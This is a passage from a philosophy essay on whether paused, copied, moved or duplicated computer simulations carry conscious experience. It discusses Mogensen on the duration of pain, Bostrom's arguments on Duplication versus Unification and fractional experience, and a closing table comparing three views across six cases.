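If consciousness can hold an experience in this way, someone might say the idle computer holds its experience between steps. But a disk also holds a state, so they would need to explain why the disk isn't conscious too. They could point to the activity that keeps a display or a brain going while an image stays the same, but an idle computer may have no such activity.

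Even if two runs contain the same experiences, they might not contain the same amount of pain. Mogensen imagines tiny probes that record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman named Simone throughout her life. After she dies, people use the recordings to simulate her life at different speeds, with one simulation taking less than an hour and another taking decades. Many people think each simulated life is as good or bad as Simone's, as far as its experiences are concerned. They conclude that pain matters according to how long it feels rather than how long it lasts by the clock.

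One argument for this is that no simulated person could tell which life they were having. To check this, we have to decide which moments in the two lives to compare. If we match them by the clock, the lives are easy to tell apart, because one person may be old while the other is still a baby. If we match them by felt time, we assume that felt time is what matters. We might instead ask only whether the moments can be matched in some way so that nobody could tell paired moments apart.

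Mogensen shows that this last test is too weak. A mind with almost no memory could feel the same steady pain for either one second or two. We can match each time *t* in the shorter pain with 2*t* in the longer one, and every pair of moments will feel alike, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

Another argument relies on the simulations carrying out the same computation. A Turing machine's table lists the order of its states but not how long each one lasts, so it seems that speed can't matter to a computational mind. Mogensen replies that experience takes place in time, so a model that leaves out time may be incomplete.

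Computational functionalists can accept this and still say that a slow run has the same kinds of experience as a fast one. But the argument shows that they can't measure how much pain there is from the machine table alone. Mogensen thinks objective duration is a more plausible measure than it first seems, but he also takes seriously the possibility that neither kind of duration matters in itself.

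If consciousness has gaps, an experience might feel longer because it fills more of the available time. Suppose each moment of pain lasts 40 milliseconds and a gap of 60 milliseconds follows. Filling the gaps could multiply the time spent in pain by at most 2.5 (100/40). On this account, a simulated mind that ran a million times faster than ours couldn't have a million times as much pain in an hour.

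### Moving a run and joining two runs

Suppose we save the two-cell machine's state at 11, switch the machine off, and load 11 into a second machine with the same cells and connections. The second machine goes to 01. If we had changed the file to 10 before loading it, it would have gone to 11 instead. The file therefore does the same job as the drawers.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* requires at least one path of influence between successive states to run through the system itself. Whether the moved run meets this requirement depends on whether we count the file as part of the system. For someone who thinks the material makes no difference, it would be odd to say that moving the cells in drawers preserves a stream but copying their digits ends it. Someone who thinks the physical wiring matters has a further reason to care about the new machine. If it is a laptop whose processor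 updates one bit at a time, IIT implies that its experience would be different even if the program continued without error.

Joining separate runs is different. Suppose one machine has reached 10, and an unrelated machine happens to be at 11. We stop the first machine, save the second machine's state and put the two states side by side. B's digit in 11 matches the first machine's previous A, as it would if both states came from one run, but the match is a coincidence because B got that digit from the second machine's earlier state.

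We can expose the difference by changing the first state before the join:

| | If the earlier state stays at 10 | If somebody changes it to 00 |
|---|---|---|
| A run that moves to another machine | 11 | 00 |
| States from unrelated runs | 11 | 11 |

If a stream needs its earlier states to affect its later ones, joining saved states from two separate runs doesn't create a single stream. Each run may have contained experience, even if we saved an hour of its states, but joining the two hours gives us a record of two streams.

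Now suppose we load the second machine's state into the first and let it run. Everything after the join follows the program, so there may be a new stretch of experience. If the machine is a simulated brain, it will remember a past that the second machine's run produced. Those memories may also describe the first machine's past correctly, if the two runs happened to match. Like Egan's Copy, the machine couldn't detect the join from its memories, so its failure to notice the join is no evidence that the earlier stream continued.

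### Two identical runs

If two runs go through the same states at the same time, there may be two experiences or only one. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that there are two, a view he calls Duplication, and against the view that there is only one, which he calls Unification.

He argues that Unification has terrible consequences for ethics. It implies that making an exact copy of a brain in severe pain would add no pain. And in an infinite universe, chance would almost certainly have produced every possible human brain state somewhere, so if Unification is true, nobody could cause any new pain.

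Unification would also undermine science. Suppose the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang is about 2.7 K. In an infinite universe, some observers will still measure 3.1 K, but far more will measure 2.7 K, so our own measurement is evidence for the correct value. If identical experiences count only once, there is just one of each possible experience, and this difference in numbers disappears.

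In a 2008 mailing-list reply, someone signing as Bruno called the ethical argument "wishful thinking". He thought ethics could survive even if every experience occurs, because some histories are relatively common and others are rare. He has a point that an unwelcome consequence doesn't make a theory false. The problem for science, like Spoilar's problem in Zuboff's story, also gives us a reason not to rely on the theory but doesn't prove it wrong.

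I think Bostrom's better reason for rejecting Unification is that it makes your experience depend on events that have no effect on you. Your brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it entered a state that another brain was in millions of years ago. Anyone who accepts Maudlin's supervenience thesis should find this as implausible as a toothache that stops when someone destroys a distant encryption key.

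Zuboff defends Unification with another thought experiment. Two identical brains lie at opposite ends of an operating table and receive the same inputs while surgeons swap their parts one by one. If you start as one of them, there seems to be no moment when you move across the table. But all your matter ends up on the other side, so Zuboff infers that you must have been on both sides from the start. Bostrom replies that there can be one experience on each side throughout, whichever brain we decide to call yours.

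### When one run becomes two

Bostrom then asks how one run could turn into two. He imagines a conscious computer made of copper wires and changes it as follows:

1. Current flows along each wire as usual.
2. We imagine a plane dividing each wire lengthwise, which no current crosses.
3. We put a thin sheet of insulation where the imaginary plane was.
4. We move the two halves apart.

After we have done the same to every part, there are two computers running the same program. Bostrom thinks the experience doubles at the third step, because imagining a plane can't create a second experience and moving two separate computers apart shouldn't either. Before the third step, current could have flowed around a blockage in one half by crossing into the other, but afterwards each half would respond on its own.

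But no current was crossing the plane before we inserted the insulating sheet, so the sheet blocks only current that might have flowed, like the metal strips in Olympia. Bostrom's answer suits someone who thinks the full set of counterfactuals matters, but they have to accept that inserting a sheet that stops no current can double the amount of pain.

Someone who relies on actual causation can't use the sheet to explain the change. They could say there were already two experiences in the undivided wires, but we could just as easily imagine dividing them into three or a hundred layers. Or they could say there is still one experience after the third step, but then it is hard to explain why moving the halves apart would create another. Actual causation deals well with idle clamps and spare machinery, but it doesn't give a clear way to count experiences.

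Bostrom also thinks there can be a fractional amount of an experience. Suppose each cell of the two-cell machine gets the right digit with a probability of 0.99. Three steps require six correct digits, so the machine completes its cycle about 94 per cent of the time (0.99⁶). If a coin toss determines each digit, the machine still completes the cycle once in 64 tries on average, but only by luck. As the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.5, there is no obvious point at which the machine stops running the program.

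Bostrom infers that a lucky run of a conscious program on unreliable parts might contain a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85. There would be less of the experience in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a particular headache than when two people do, but it wouldn't feel any fainter. This also gives him a reply to Chalmers's fading argument, because the amount of experience could shrink as neurons are replaced without any change for the person to notice.

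The idea is strange, but a sudden cut-off would be too. The idea also fits the case of states from separate runs. In a machine that sets its cells by coin toss, no state influences the next, so even if the machine produces 10, 11, 01, it has done no more than someone who finds those states in different places and writes them in a row.

### The six cases together

The table assumes that the states come from a system complex enough to be conscious. Its last two columns describe views on which two states belong to the same stream only if the later one comes from the earlier one.

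| | Stored data is enough | A running program is necessary | Causal structure is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread file | Experience, in one stream if the contents fit together | No experience in the file | No experience in the file |
| Saved states displayed in order | Experience, but the file already had it | No experience from the display | No experience from the display |
| Run paused and resumed | One stream, with the saved state still conscious during the pause | One stream, with no experience during the pause | One stream, with no experience during the pause |
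| Run resumed on another machine | One stream | One stream, because the program carries on | One stream if the new machine has the right structure and influence can pass through the file |
| States from separate runs placed side by side | One stream if the contents fit together | Separate streams in the original runs, and none from joining them | Separate streams in the original runs, and none from joining them |
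| Two identical runs | One experience if only the information counts, or two if each copy counts | Two experiences, one for each run | Two if the runs are independent, but the number is unclear when they share wires |

None of the three views settles whether the experiences belong to the same person. Suppose we copy a simulated woman to a second machine and then run the simulation on both. Both runs start from her earlier state, so each continues her stream equally well, though their thoughts may soon differ. If being the same person depends on memories, both runs qualify equally, but if it depends on staying on the same machine, only the run on the first machine qualifies. Bostrom leaves this question aside, but notes that someone could hold that one person has two identical experiences at once, or that two people share a single experience.
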